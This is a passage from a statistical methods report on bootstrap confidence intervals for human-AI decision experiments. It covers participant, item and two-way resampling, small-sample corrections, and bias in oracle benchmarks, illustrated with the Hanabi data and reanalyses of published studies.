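*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, September 2026) reports intervals for several resampling units side by side, which few papers do. It studies Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and have to rely on hints. For each card played, the paper calculates the chance that the play would fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The "convention gap" is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one, so a positive gap means that players failed less often than predicted.

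The human-AI data come from a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played 2,040 games with one of three rule-based programs, called Full, Intentional and Outer, so they are not evidence about current AI. Full and Intentional choose hints by reasoning about what the human will do with them, while Outer does not. Over 15,472 human plays, the gap was 16.4 percentage points. The table gives the width of its 95% bootstrap interval, in percentage points, when the unit is a single play, a whole game or a whole person. The last row is for games between two humans on a public website.

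| Data | Plays | Games | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with any AI | 1.15 | 1.34 | 2.73 |
| Humans with Full | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Humans with Intentional | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Humans with Outer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Human pairs | 1.34 | 1.68 | 3.26 |

Resampling games instead of plays barely changes the intervals, so most of the dependence must be between games by the same person. For human-AI play as a whole, resampling participants instead of plays makes the interval 2.4 times as wide and the variance about 5.6 times as large. The gap is still far from zero, but an analyst using the narrow interval to detect a difference of one or two points would reach the wrong conclusion.

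For human pairs, the participant is too small a unit to resample, because each person's results also depend on their partner. Fukushima and colleagues therefore linked all players who had shared a game and resampled the resulting 65 clusters, which widened the interval to 4.57 points. A study in which teams discuss the AI's advice has the same problem, so the analyst should resample whole teams.

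The human-AI figures have a further weakness. The median participant played two games, but two enthusiasts supplied 53% of all the plays. Fukushima and colleagues measure this concentration with an effective number of participants,

(Σw)²/Σw²

where w is the number of plays by each participant. If all 228 had played equally often, the result would be 228. It is 6.9.

The gaps reported with each enthusiast left out imply that the two players' own gaps were about 17.5 and 14.3 points. The participant interval is narrow because both happen to be close to the overall gap of 16.4. If one had been 10 points above the average and the other 10 below, the interval would have been roughly 15 points wide instead of 2.73. The width therefore depends heavily on how two particular people played, and is a poor guide to how much participants in general differ. The row for Full calls for the same caution,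 since resampling participants hardly widens the interval there.

The comparison also depends on the choice of weights. When every play counted equally, the human gap was 3.9 points larger with Full than with Intentional, and the participant interval excluded zero. Weighting participants equally instead changed the difference to −0.3 points. Fukushima and colleagues rightly decline to rank the two programs. The finding that both programs did much better than Outer is much more secure, since it held under either weighting and after removing the two enthusiasts. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by capping the number of trials per person.

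### When there are too few participants

The participant bootstrap uses the sample to estimate how much people differ. This works well with 200 participants, but a sample of ten can easily lack anyone unusually good or bad, which makes the interval too narrow. The bootstrap standard error is also slightly too small on average, as Hesterberg's formula showed earlier. The table shows the combined effect for a simple average, assuming that participants' own averages are normally distributed and that everyone completes the same number of trials.

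| Participants | True coverage of a "95%" interval | Extra width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 22% |
| 30 | 94% | 6% |
| 200 | 95% | 1% |

Very unequal participation has a similar effect to having few participants, so the Hanabi study's 228 people may behave more like seven.

Economists encountered this problem early because they often compare policies across a few states or regions. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) studied it with simulations. Economists usually use the cluster-robust standard error, which allows for any pattern of correlation within a group but relies on having many groups. With 5 to 30 groups, tests based on it reject true hypotheses too often. In the paper's main result, standard methods rejected true hypotheses about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and the best bootstrap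 methods brought the rate back to 5%.

Resampling whole groups was not enough to achieve this. Cameron and colleagues distinguish between two uses of the bootstrap. It is commonly used to estimate a standard error, which has no theoretical advantage over the ordinary formula when there are few groups. Bootstrapping the t-statistic, which is the estimate's distance from the hypothesised value divided by its standard error, does have an advantage, because the standard error varies across resamples and the result therefore reflects its uncertainty. The standard error in the t-statistic must also account for grouping. An earlier study that bootstrapped t-statistics with ordinary standard errors did worse than the cluster-robust formula without a bootstrap.

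The wild cluster bootstrap is their extension of an older method to grouped data. It doesn't draw participants at all. Everyone appears once in every resample, and chance enters through the signs of their deviations. To test whether a team's true lead over the AI is zero, the analyst:

1. calculates how far each trial's payoff is from the value it would have on average if the lead were zero;
2. flips a coin for each participant, and reverses the sign of *all* her deviations if it comes up tails;
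3. recomputes the t-statistic with the new values;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, and counts how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Since all of a participant's deviations flip together, their correlation survives.

Suppose a pilot of the re-arrest study has six participants. With the AI's help they get 19, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 13 profiles right, while the AI alone gets 14. Their leads are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, an average of 2.3 profiles. The participant bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.8, which suggests that the team is better, but six people are too few to settle the matter. If a coin toss decides the sign of each lead, there are 64 possible patterns. The real leads add up to 14, and six of the patterns give a total of at least 14 in either direction, so the p-value is 6/64, or 9.4%. (With a simple average like this one, comparing totals gives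 the same answer as comparing t-statistics.) An ordinary t-test on the six leads gives a p-value of 4.6%.

With five participants, the wild cluster bootstrap can assign only 32 patterns of random signs. Reversing every sign in a pattern gives a test statistic of the same size, so the p-value can never fall below 2/32, or 6.3%. The method can also fail badly when participants contribute very unequal numbers of trials or when only a few received the treatment. In the Hanabi data, the result would depend largely on the signs assigned to two participants.

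Reversing deviations works for averages such as B and for differences between averages, but not for R∅ and R. If the AI's average payoff is 35 cents, a trial that paid 50 is 15 cents above average, and reversing the sign turns it into a trial that paid 20, which the scoring rule doesn't allow. This is harmless when the analyst only adds payoffs up. But R∅ and R require choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, and a payoff of 20 cents belongs to neither a right answer nor a wrong one. For these benchmarks, an analyst with a handful of participants has to use the participant bootstrap and assume that the interval is too narrow.

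## When participants judge the same items

The participant bootstrap gives an interval of 34.8 to 37.2 cents, but it holds the 20 profiles fixed. A court considering the AI would want to know about defendants it has yet to see, and another 20 profiles might have been harder or included more cases that the AI gets wrong.

### These items, or items like these?

The analyst has to decide whether the study's claim is about the items participants judged or about the kind of task those items represent.

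Treating the items as fixed is correct when the question is only about those items, as when a hospital wants to know how its doctors and an AI did on last month's scans. It is also enough to show that something can happen. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the source of the law-school admission data in section 2, examined whether explanations can help a team outperform both of its members, and one set of questions on which a team did so would show that they can. There is also a reasonable objection to resampling items. Researchers seldom draw items at random. They choose items that are readable, or that bring the AI's accuracy close to people's, so resampling them simulates draws from a population that nobody has defined.

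Still, most papers make claims about the task. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, point out that the writers of a reasoning test design its questions as interchangeable measures of the same ability, so a result about reasoning should hold for different questions. If the population of items is vague, the researchers should explain how they selected the items. Leaving the items out of the calculation assumes that a different set would have given the same average, which is a much stronger assumption than treating the items as a sample from a vaguely defined population.

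Each choice permits a different conclusion:

- With fixed items: "On these 20 profiles, participants with the AI earned 36 cents per trial (95% interval 34.8 to 37.2)."
- With sampled items: "On profiles selected in the same way, participants with the AI earn about 36 cents per trial (95% interval 32 to 40)."

A reviewer can check whether the claims in an abstract match the resampling unit in the methods section. For example, a claim about "recidivism prediction" is too broad if the interval holds the profiles fixed.

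### The variance of the average

The wider interval comes from a short derivation. Write the payoff of one trial as

X = μ + a + b + e

where μ is the overall average, a is how far the participant is above or below it, b is how much easier or harder the item is, and e is everything else, including luck and any special knowledge this person has of this item. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to σ², the variance of a single trial. Let ρp be the participants' share of σ² and ρi the items' share, which leaves 1 − ρp − ρi for e.

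When P participants all judge the same I items, the average payoff contains P different values of a, I values of b and PI values of e. The variance of an average of unrelated values is their variance divided by how many there are, so

Var(B) = σ²[ρp/P + ρi/I + (1 − ρp − ρi)/(PI)]

With ρi = 0, this is the design-effect formula from the previous section.

In the running example σ² is 50² × 0.72 × 0.28, or 504 squared cents. Taking ρp = 0.1 as before and ρi = 0.15,

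Var(B) = 504 × (0.1/200 + 0.15/20 + 0.75/4,000) ≈ 4.13

The standard error is 2.03 cents, and the interval runs from 32.0 to 40.0 cents. Items account for 92% of the variance of the estimate because there are only 20 of them, compared with 200 participants. In a single trial, items contribute only 1.5 times as much variance as participants.

A ρi of 0.15 means the team's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across profiles. To check the item part by hand, an analyst can average each profile's payoff over the 200 participants, take the standard deviation of the 20 averages (about 8.8 cents here) and divide it by √20, which gives 1.97 cents.

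With new profiles, the AI's estimated payoff of 35 cents also has a standard error, about 5.1 cents. Checking whether 35 lies inside the team's new interval would therefore be a mistake, because that treats 35 as fixed. The comparison requires an interval for the team's lead over the AI, which section 6 calculates.

### More people or more items

For designs in which participants see different items, Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a more general formula. With N trials in all, it can be written as

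Var(B) = σ²[νpρp + νiρi + (1 − ρp − ρi)]/N

Here νp is the number of trials that share a participant with a given trial, including that trial, averaged over all trials, and νi is the same average for items. In the running example, νp is 20 and νi is 200, so the design effect, which is the part in square brackets, is 32.75. The 4,000 trials therefore contain about as much information on B as 122 independent trials.

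The table compares ways of enlarging or rearranging the study, with the same ρp and ρi throughout.

| Design | Trials | Standard error of B (cents) | 95% interval (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, same 20 profiles | 4,000 | 2.03 | 32.0–40.0 |
| 400 people, same 20 profiles | 8,000 | 1.99 | 32.1–39.9 |
| 2,000 people, same 20 profiles | 40,000 | 1.95 | 32.2–39.8 |
| 200 people, same 40 profiles | 8,000 | 1.48 | 33.1–38.9 |
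| 200 people, 20 profiles each from a bank of 200 | 4,000 | 0.85 | 34.3–37.7 |
| 200 people, 20 profiles each, none repeated | 4,000 | 0.60 | 34.8–37.2 |

Recruiting ten times as many participants would shorten the interval by less than half a cent, and even an unlimited number could not bring the standard error below 1.94 cents. Drawing each person's 20 profiles from a bank of 200 would more than halve the standard error without adding any trials. The previous section's advice to recruit more people instead of showing each person more profiles holds only if the profiles are fixed or numerous.

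Using a bank of profiles makes participants' scores harder to compare, because some people happen to get harder profiles. Each profile also gets 20 answers instead of 200, so researchers learn less about any one profile. For a claim about the task, the benefits usually outweigh these drawbacks. Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset has this kind of design, with 667 people giving 11,008 answers to 396 questions, or about 28 answers per question.

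### Two-way resampling

The bootstrap can imitate a study that recruits new people *and* selects new items. For the running example, the analyst:

1. draws 100 participants with replacement from each condition, and counts how often each person comes up;
2. separately draws 20 profiles with replacement from the 20, and counts how often each profile comes up;
3. gives every trial a weight equal to its participant's count times its profile's count;
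4. recomputes the payoffs with those weights, dividing by the total weight, and repeats the process as before.

Here is one resample from an invented study with three participants and three profiles. Each cell has the payoff in cents, followed by the trial's weight.

| | Profile 1 (drawn 0 times) | Profile 2 (drawn once) | Profile 3 (drawn twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A (drawn twice) | 50 × 0 | 50 × 2 | 0 × 4 |
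| Participant B (drawn 0 times) | 50 × 0 | 0 × 0 | 50 × 0 |
| Participant C (drawn once) | 50 × 0 | 50 × 1 | 0 × 2 |

The observed average is 33.3 cents. In the resample, the payoffs add up to 150 cents over a total weight of 9, an average of 16.7 cents. The resample omits the easy first profile and counts the hard third one twice for every participant. Step 2 draws one set of profiles for the whole resample because, with a separate set for each participant, the hard and easy draws would largely cancel out over 200 people and the interval would again be too narrow.

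When everyone judges every item, the weights always add up to the number of trials. In a bank design, the total changes from one resample to the next, so the division in step 4 matters. If a participant judged the same item more than once, each of those rows gets the full product. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the example of a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times. Each of the five rows they share appears six times, making 30 rows.

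The method works better for B than for Rᵐ, the best payoff at a participant's own rate of following the AI, because redrawing a participant's profiles biases Rᵐ, as in section 2. Reporting Rᵐ with the items fixed is safer.

The next table shows what each resampling unit would give, on average, for B in the running example.

| What the computer draws | 95% interval (cents) | What a repeat of the study would change |
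|---|---|---|
| Single trials | 35.3–36.7 | 4,000 unrelated decisions |
| Participants | 34.8–37.2 | the people |
| Profiles | 32.2–39.8 | the profiles |
| Participants and profiles | 32.0–40.0 | both |

Some researchers resample one grouping at a time and report both intervals. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied whether a language model that keeps giving the same answer is likely to be correct. Each of 53 people put a set of questions to the models 50 times, and the sets overlapped. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.123 higher when the models were told to reason step by step. The interval for this increase included zero when Ding resampled people and then questions within people (−0.030 to 0.265), but not when Ding resampled questions alone (0.016 to 0.238).

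Publishing both intervals is better than choosing the convenient one, and Ding calls the effect marginal. But neither interval shows how much the result would vary if the study were repeated with new people and new questions. Resampling questions leaves out the differences between people, while the other scheme treats each person's questions as a separate draw, even though many people had the same ones.

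### Why no simple scheme is exact

The participant bootstrap's bias disappears as the number of participants grows, but the bias of two-way resampling may not. McCullagh (2000) proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* that, for a table of participants by items, no ordinary resampling scheme estimates the variance of the average correctly in every case, even when the table is very large.

The proof starts from the estimate that *is* correct on average. It adds the spread between participants' averages to the spread between items' averages, and then subtracts the leftover spread, because both of the others already contain it. In symbols,

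(MSp + MSi − MSe)/(PI)

where MSp, MSi and MSe are the mean squares for participants, items and leftovers that any analysis-of-variance program prints.

The subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. Suppose two people judge two profiles, and each is right about a different one. Each person and each profile averages 25 cents, so MSp and MSi are zero. MSe is 2,500, and the estimated variance is −625 squared cents.

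McCullagh showed that any variance estimate of the same mathematical form that is right in large samples is negative for some datasets. The variance of a set of resampled averages can't be negative, so no resampling scheme whose drawing rules are independent of the payoffs can match such an estimate. McCullagh doubted that a scheme adapted to the data would do better, but could not prove that it wouldn't.

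This matters less in practice because two-way resampling usually makes the interval too wide. It counts the leftover part e three times. Each participant's average and each item's average contain some leftover noise, so drawing participants reproduces it once and drawing items reproduces it again. The chance pairing of the drawn participants with the drawn items adds it a third time. In Owen's approximation for large datasets, the bootstrap adds 2 to both νp and νi and triples the leftover share.

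The extra terms are small compared with νp and νi if participants and items differ, but if they don't differ at all, the variance estimate is three times too large. Owen developed the method with data such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings in mind, where νi for films is about 56,200. Resampling single ratings in that data would miss nearly all of the variance from films. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, argue that overstating the variance by at most a factor of three is far more acceptable than understating it by a factor of up to 56,200.

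Studies of human-AI decisions have far fewer items than Netflix has films, and this changes the picture. McCullagh's exact results for complete tables allow a calculation for 200 participants and 20 profiles:

| Participants' share (ρp) | Items' share (ρi) | True standard error of B (cents) | Two-way bootstrap, on average (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
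| 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Two errors cancel in the last row. The bootstrap overstates the leftover part by a factor of 2.9, but understates the item part by 5% because there are only 20 items. If the items differed even more, the result would be slightly too small. So the method's reputation for being conservative doesn't apply to a study in which everyone judges the same few items.

The interval also needs the previous section's small-sample allowance, applied to items. With 20 items, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 93% of the time and should be about 10% wider. In the bank design, by contrast, each trial shares its profile with only 19 others, and the bootstrap standard error would be about 15% too large.

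Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the single-trial variance from the two-way variance. He was inclined to accept a slightly wide interval instead, because the corrected variance can be negative. In the running example, the correction would make the interval worse, because the uncorrected bootstrap interval isn't too wide.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method is valid in large samples not only for simple averages but for any estimate that changes smoothly with the data. This doesn't contradict McCullagh, whose problem case is data in which neither participants nor items differ much. R∅ and R are not smooth, and the next section deals with them. For B alone, an analyst can use the mean-squares formula instead of the bootstrap if the formula gives a positive answer.

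Owen and Eckles extend the idea by replacing the counts with random weights that have a mean and variance of 1, such as draws from an exponential distribution. These weights keep every participant and item in every resample, which helps when a small group of items might otherwise drop out. They also allow more than two groupings. If a study samples AI systems as well as people and items, the analyst multiplies three weights. In the worst case, the bootstrap then overstates the variance by a factor of seven, up from three with two groupings.

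### A reanalysis with the items as a sample

Riedl and Weidmann applied the distinction between fixed and sampled items to the released data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The AI systems were older classifiers built for each task, and they gave every participant the same answers. The results show how much a conclusion can depend on whether the analysis treats items as fixed or sampled.

The experiment had 1,621 participants, of whom 283 worked alone and 1,338 saw the AI's answer, usually with an explanation. Each person did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 book reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 beer reviews, or answering 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The total of 65,840 answers implies that 507 people took the LSAT task. The study therefore had many participants but very few questions. Because explanations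 had not helped, Riedl and Weidmann pooled the conditions in which people saw the AI's answer.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items (AI wrong on) | 50 (8) | 50 (8) | 20 (7) |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Team's lead over its better member, with items sampled (points) | +3.6 [1.0, 6.6] | +4.8 [1.0, 7.2] | +4.2 [−2.1, 9.9] |

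On the items in the study, the team outperformed both of its members on all three tasks, as Bansal and colleagues reported. When the items are treated as a sample, the confidence interval for the team's lead excludes zero for both kinds of review but not for the LSAT.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the LSAT finding does not generalize beyond the questions used, which is a little too strong. The estimated LSAT lead lies between the other two, and only its interval is different. The data are consistent with anything from a deficit of two points to a lead of nearly ten on new questions. Twenty questions are too few to determine whether the finding generalizes, regardless of the number of participants.

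### How the intervals were made

For each task, Riedl and Weidmann fitted one regression model with effects for both individuals and items, a general alternative to resampling (see section 8). From the model they computed how accurate people in general would be on each item, with and without the AI. They then had to allow for the choice of items. A few items were much harder than the rest, so the usual assumption that item effects follow a normal distribution would have misstated the average.

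Instead they used a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each item a random weight from a Dirichlet distribution. A computer draws an exponential random number for each item and divides it by the total. For the LSAT, the 13 questions that the AI got right share 65% of the weight in every draw, and the seven it got wrong share the other 35%. The weights vary at random within each group. Repeating this for many draws from the model produces the distribution of the lead.

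With so few items, the intervals are probably still too narrow. For k items, the variance from Dirichlet weights is (k − 1)/(k + 1) times the unbiased estimate. For the seven LSAT questions that the AI got wrong, this makes the item part of the standard error about 13% too small.

### Where the lead came from

Separating the items by whether the AI was right shows how the teams gained and lost.

| Change in accuracy from seeing the AI (points) | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
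|---|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Items the AI got wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |
| Share of the oracle gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |

People with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. These losses also hold on all three tasks when the items are treated as a sample. People with the AI still did better overall because the AI was usually right and people tended to follow it.

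The last row compares the team with an oracle that takes the AI's answer whenever it is correct and a lone person's answer otherwise. On the LSAT the oracle would score 85.5%, 20.5 points above the AI, and the team achieved 4.3 of those points. In this report's terms, the share achieved is (B − R∅)/Δ, with R computed as if the signal revealed who was right. Riedl and Weidmann call the shares upper bounds, since a team could beat the oracle by working out answers neither member would have reached alone. But a real decision-maker never knows for certain who is right, so the achievable gain was probably smaller and the teams' share of it larger. This second qualification seems more important here, because the advice was static and there was no conversation.

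The split also helps to judge the ρi of 0.15 in the running example. The published figures imply that people with the AI answered about 83% of LSAT questions correctly when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong. That difference accounts for about 16% of the variance in a single answer, before allowing for any other variation in difficulty. The corresponding share is about 11% for book reviews and 5% for beer reviews.

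### What a fixed AI accuracy leaves out

Because the weights within each group always have the same total, the AI scores exactly 65% on the LSAT in every draw. This is like repeating the study with 20 questions again chosen so that the AI gets 13 right. Bansal and colleagues controlled the AI's accuracy to keep it close to people's, so holding it fixed is defensible. But this is a narrower test than whether the team would beat the AI on a fresh set of LSAT questions.

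If the AI is right on a share q of the questions, and people respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, the figures above imply that the team scores roughly 44 + 38q per cent. The AI alone scores 100q per cent. The team leads by about 4 points if the AI gets 13 out of 20 questions right and by about 1 point if it gets 14, but trails by about 2 points if it gets 15. An AI with a true accuracy of 65% would get 15 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

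The beer-review result is also vulnerable, because the team's lead would disappear if the AI got 45 of the 50 reviews right instead of 42, which would happen by chance in about one set of reviews in six. Including this variation would widen the published interval for the lead over the AI to roughly −4 to 14 points. The book-review lead is less vulnerable, because people alone did better than the AI on that task, and the AI would have to get about 47 right to match the team.

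Riedl and Weidmann's results also cast doubt on the assumption that people would respond in the same way. In a separate model, they measured each person's judgment and deference. Judgment was the person's average accuracy across items where the AI was right and items where it was wrong, and deference was how much more accurate the person was when the AI was right. People differed in deference nearly as much as in judgment on the beer reviews and the LSAT, and about half as much on the book reviews. Someone who defers a lot will look skilled with an accurate AI and unskilled with a poor one. People might also defer less to an AI they saw make more mistakes.

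Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty without recruiting more participants by running the AI on thousands of items to measure its accuracy. They can then weight the team's results on the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong by each group's share of that larger set. In the running example, if the AI were right on 75% of a large set of profiles, the 14 profiles it got right would together have a weight of 75% instead of 70%. The analyst would still have to resample the profiles within each group, and the six that the AI got wrong would remain the weakest part of the evidence.

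## Benchmarks that pick the best option

The estimate of B is as likely to be too high as too low, but the estimates of R∅ and R are too high on average. An analyst calculates each of these two benchmarks by comparing two noisy estimates and keeping the larger, which is often the one that chance has inflated. The resulting error is usually small for R∅, but for R it can be larger than any other source of error in the study. The bootstrap does little to reveal this error because it measures spread, not bias.

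### An ideal decision-maker who has seen the answers

To calculate R, the analyst needs to know how often the human and the AI are right given each signal, and can estimate this only from the study's data. In the running example, the signal includes the profile. All 200 rows for a profile have the same outcome, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to those rows knows whether that defendant was re-arrested and sides with whoever was right. The same happens when each signal has only one observation. As Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the ideal decision-maker then appears to know the true state with certainty.

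Such a decision-maker loses only when both answers are wrong. If the errors of the human and the AI are independent, that happens on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of trials, so the score is 88%, or 44 cents. But suppose that nothing in a profile reveals who is right. The best policy is then to follow the AI every time, and the true R is 35 cents. The estimate is 9 cents too high, and so is Δ, whose true value is zero. (The team's 36 cents would then be luck, or the work of participants who overruled both answers.)

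Resampling single trials gives a standard error of 50 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 4,000) ≈ 0.26 cents and an interval of about 43.5 to 44.5 cents. The true value is 35 standard errors below the estimate. It makes no difference whether the analyst keeps the beliefs fixed, as Algorithm 7 does, or recomputes them, because every resample draws on the same rows with the same answers. Resampling participants or profiles changes the width of the interval but leaves its centre near 44.

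Analysts sometimes estimate bias with the bootstrap by subtracting the observed estimate from the average of the resampled estimates. Here both are 44 cents, so the estimated bias is zero.

How far off the 44-cent figure is depends on the task. The text of a law-school admission test question determines the right answer, so a good enough reasoner could tell which adviser was right. But a person's profile doesn't determine whether they will be re-arrested, so an ideal decision-maker who always knows which adviser is right is using information that nobody could have had when making the prediction.

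### An upper and a lower bound

Guo and colleagues recognise the problem in their 2024 framework and propose two estimates of R. The upper bound is the calculation above, which fits and scores the ideal decision-maker on the same data. For the lower bound, the analyst groups similar signals into k clusters, for example with k-means, and shows the ideal decision-maker only the cluster. This is a lower bound because an ideal decision-maker with the full signal could always do the same grouping, and so achieve at least as high a payoff.

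That argument applies to the true payoff of the clustered policy, but the estimate can still overfit if the clusters are small. The table shows how much it overfits in the running example when nothing reveals who is right and every trial has a new profile. The true R is 35 cents throughout.

| Trials used to fit each cluster | Score on the same trials (cents) | Score on new trials (cents) |
|---|---|---|
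| 1 | 44.0 | 34.1 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 33.7 |
| 20 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| 100 | 35.1 | 34.7 |

The score on new trials is below 35 because the fitted policy follows the human in clusters where the human was just lucky. Guo and colleagues therefore split the data at random into a training set and a test set, and choose k to balance a higher payoff against a wider gap between the two scores. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses an explicit rule. It searches a grid of numbers of clusters and keeps the setting with the highest payoff among those whose training score exceeds the test score by less than 0.01. On a 50-cent scale this limit is half a cent, and only the last row of the table would meet it.

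The bootstrap's bias estimate also becomes useful once clusters are large enough. With 20 trials per cluster, the estimate of R is 36.1 cents and the true value is 35. The resampled values average about 37.1 cents, so the bootstrap estimates the bias at about 1 cent, and subtracting it gives about 35.1. With five trials per cluster, the same correction removes only about half of the bias. If the middle 95% of resampled values is reported without correction, the interval is centred further from the truth than the original estimate.

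After clustering, participants still see the whole profile but the ideal decision-maker sees only its cluster, so B can legitimately exceed the lower bound. Guo and colleagues suggest showing participants the clustered signals too, which restores the comparison but changes the task. Clustering can also make an AI's explanation look more informative than the data behind it. An explanation computed from the profile and the AI's answer adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who has both, so they restrict their algorithm to clusterings that keep the explanation no more informative than those data.

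The main figures in the 2024 framework use the upper bound. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with clustered signals and reach the same conclusions about all three experiments. Whether this is an independent check depends on how they split the data.

### How random splits leak

A test set can reveal overfitting only if it contains information that the training set lacks. If an analyst randomly splits the 4,000 rows of the running example into halves, each profile has about 100 rows in each half. The ideal decision-maker learns the outcome of all 20 profiles from the training rows and scores 44 cents on the test rows as well. The gap between the two scores is close to zero, so the analyst accepts a benchmark that is 9 cents too high.

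This could have affected the published reanalyses. Both of Guo's papers describe random splits of the observations. Bansal and colleagues' tasks had only 20 questions or 50 reviews, each judged by hundreds of people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses the review tasks, and its example grid starts at 50 clusters for the text, enough to give every review its own cluster. The test set would have revealed this if each row is a review, but not if each row is an individual decision. The grid is only an example and the released code may do something else, but a reviewer should check what the rows are before treating a clustered benchmark as a lower bound.

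Resampling causes a second leak between training and test data, even in studies where every trial has a different item. A bootstrap resample contains duplicate rows, so if the analyst splits it after resampling, copies of one row can land in both sets. With an even split, about 39% of test rows have a copy in the training set. The ideal decision-maker earns 44 cents on those rows and 35 on the rest, an average of 38.5. With four fifths of the rows in the training set, the share is 55% and the average is 40 cents. The observed data has no such copies and would give 35 cents, while nearly all the resampled values would be several cents higher.

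To prevent both leaks, the analyst splits by item before resampling:

1. assign each profile to one of, say, five groups, and keep that assignment throughout;
2. draw participants and profiles as in the earlier sections, with every copy of a profile staying in its original group;
3. for each group, fit the ideal decision-maker to the other four groups and score it on this one;
4. average the scores to get R, and compute B and R∅ from the same resample.

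The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters using only the training groups, because choosing it by the test score lets the test data influence the fit. Nearly identical items, such as two X-rays of one patient, should share a group. If the benchmark is meant for new participants and the signal includes information about each person's habits, no person's data can appear in both the training and test groups.

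With 20 profiles, this procedure mostly shows how poorly the study estimates R. Each fit to the full data uses 16 profiles, but a resample of 20 contains only about 13 different ones, which leaves roughly 10 for each fit. The resampled values therefore tend to be lower than the estimate from the full data. The estimate of R can even fall below R∅, which makes the estimated Δ negative. The true Δ can't be negative, but replacing negative estimates with zero would push the average up again, because it discards errors in only one direction. Leaving them in and reporting a wide interval is better.

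### Predicting the outcome instead of clustering

Clusters work badly for images and long texts. In their 2025 paper on complementary information, Guo and colleagues use a predictive model instead. The analyst trains a model to estimate the probability of each outcome from the signal and treats its predictions as the ideal decision-maker's beliefs. On each trial, the analyst picks the action with the highest expected payoff and scores that action against the true outcome. To measure what a signal adds, the analyst repeats the procedure without the signal and takes the difference between the scores.

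The paper gives a guarantee in terms of calibration error. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 30% turn out positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual frequencies. If payoffs range from M₁ to M₂, then

regret ≤ 2(M₂ − M₁) × ECE

Regret here means only the payoff that the decision-maker could gain by systematically replacing one action with another, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the model advised leaving it at home. It doesn't include what a better model could have learned from the signal. A model that predicts the overall re-arrest rate for every defendant is perfectly calibrated but makes no use of their profiles. A model that has memorised every outcome is also perfectly calibrated on its own training data. The bound is zero for both, so a low calibration error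 is reassuring only when it is measured on new items, and even then only about one kind of error.

Guo and colleagues tested three models on predicting cardiac dysfunction from chest X-rays, with a payoff of one minus the squared error. The last column shows their formula applied to the calibration errors they report.

| Model | Calibration error | Estimated value of the X-ray | Bound on regret |
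|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Neural network | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

The highest estimate is 43% above the lowest, for the same images and the same payoff. A bootstrap interval built around a single model would not show this difference, so an analyst should report results from several models. The bound is too loose to show which estimate is best. For two of the models, it is almost as large as the estimate itself. With 50 cents at stake, a calibration error of 0.03 would allow 3 cents of regret, three times the team's lead in the running example.

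Guo and colleagues take the results as support for using calibration error to judge quality, since the best-calibrated model gave the X-ray the highest value. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the table's other figures don't fit the reported values well. The average payoffs were 0.834, 0.841 and 0.853, with the neural network highest. The value of the X-ray should be the average payoff minus that of the best fixed prediction, which is the same for every model, so the neural network should have ranked first, but it ranked last. The payoffs and the values may come from different rows of data. The algorithm as written scores each model on the data used to train it, which would favour a flexible method such as gradient boosting.

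### The better of two advisers

R∅ involves a single choice between the human and the AI over the whole study, so it overfits much less than R. The size of the error follows from writing the maximum as

max(H, A) = (H + A)/2 + |H − A|/2

where H and A are the observed average payoffs of the human and the AI. The first part is right on average. If the two are truly equal, H − A varies around zero with some standard error s, and the average size of a normal variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. Half of this is 0.4s, so at a tie R∅ is too high by about 0.4 standard errors of the difference.

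In the running example, the AI leads by 5 cents. With the profiles fixed, only the participants' average varies, with a standard error of about 0.66 cents if ρ is 0.1 as before. The lead is more than seven standard errors, so the AI comes out ahead in practically every resample and R∅ behaves like an ordinary average. With new profiles, the AI's own payoff has a standard error of 5.1 cents, and the standard error of the difference could be about 5.5 cents. R∅ would then be too high by about half a cent on average, and by 2.2 cents if the human and the AI had equal true payoffs.

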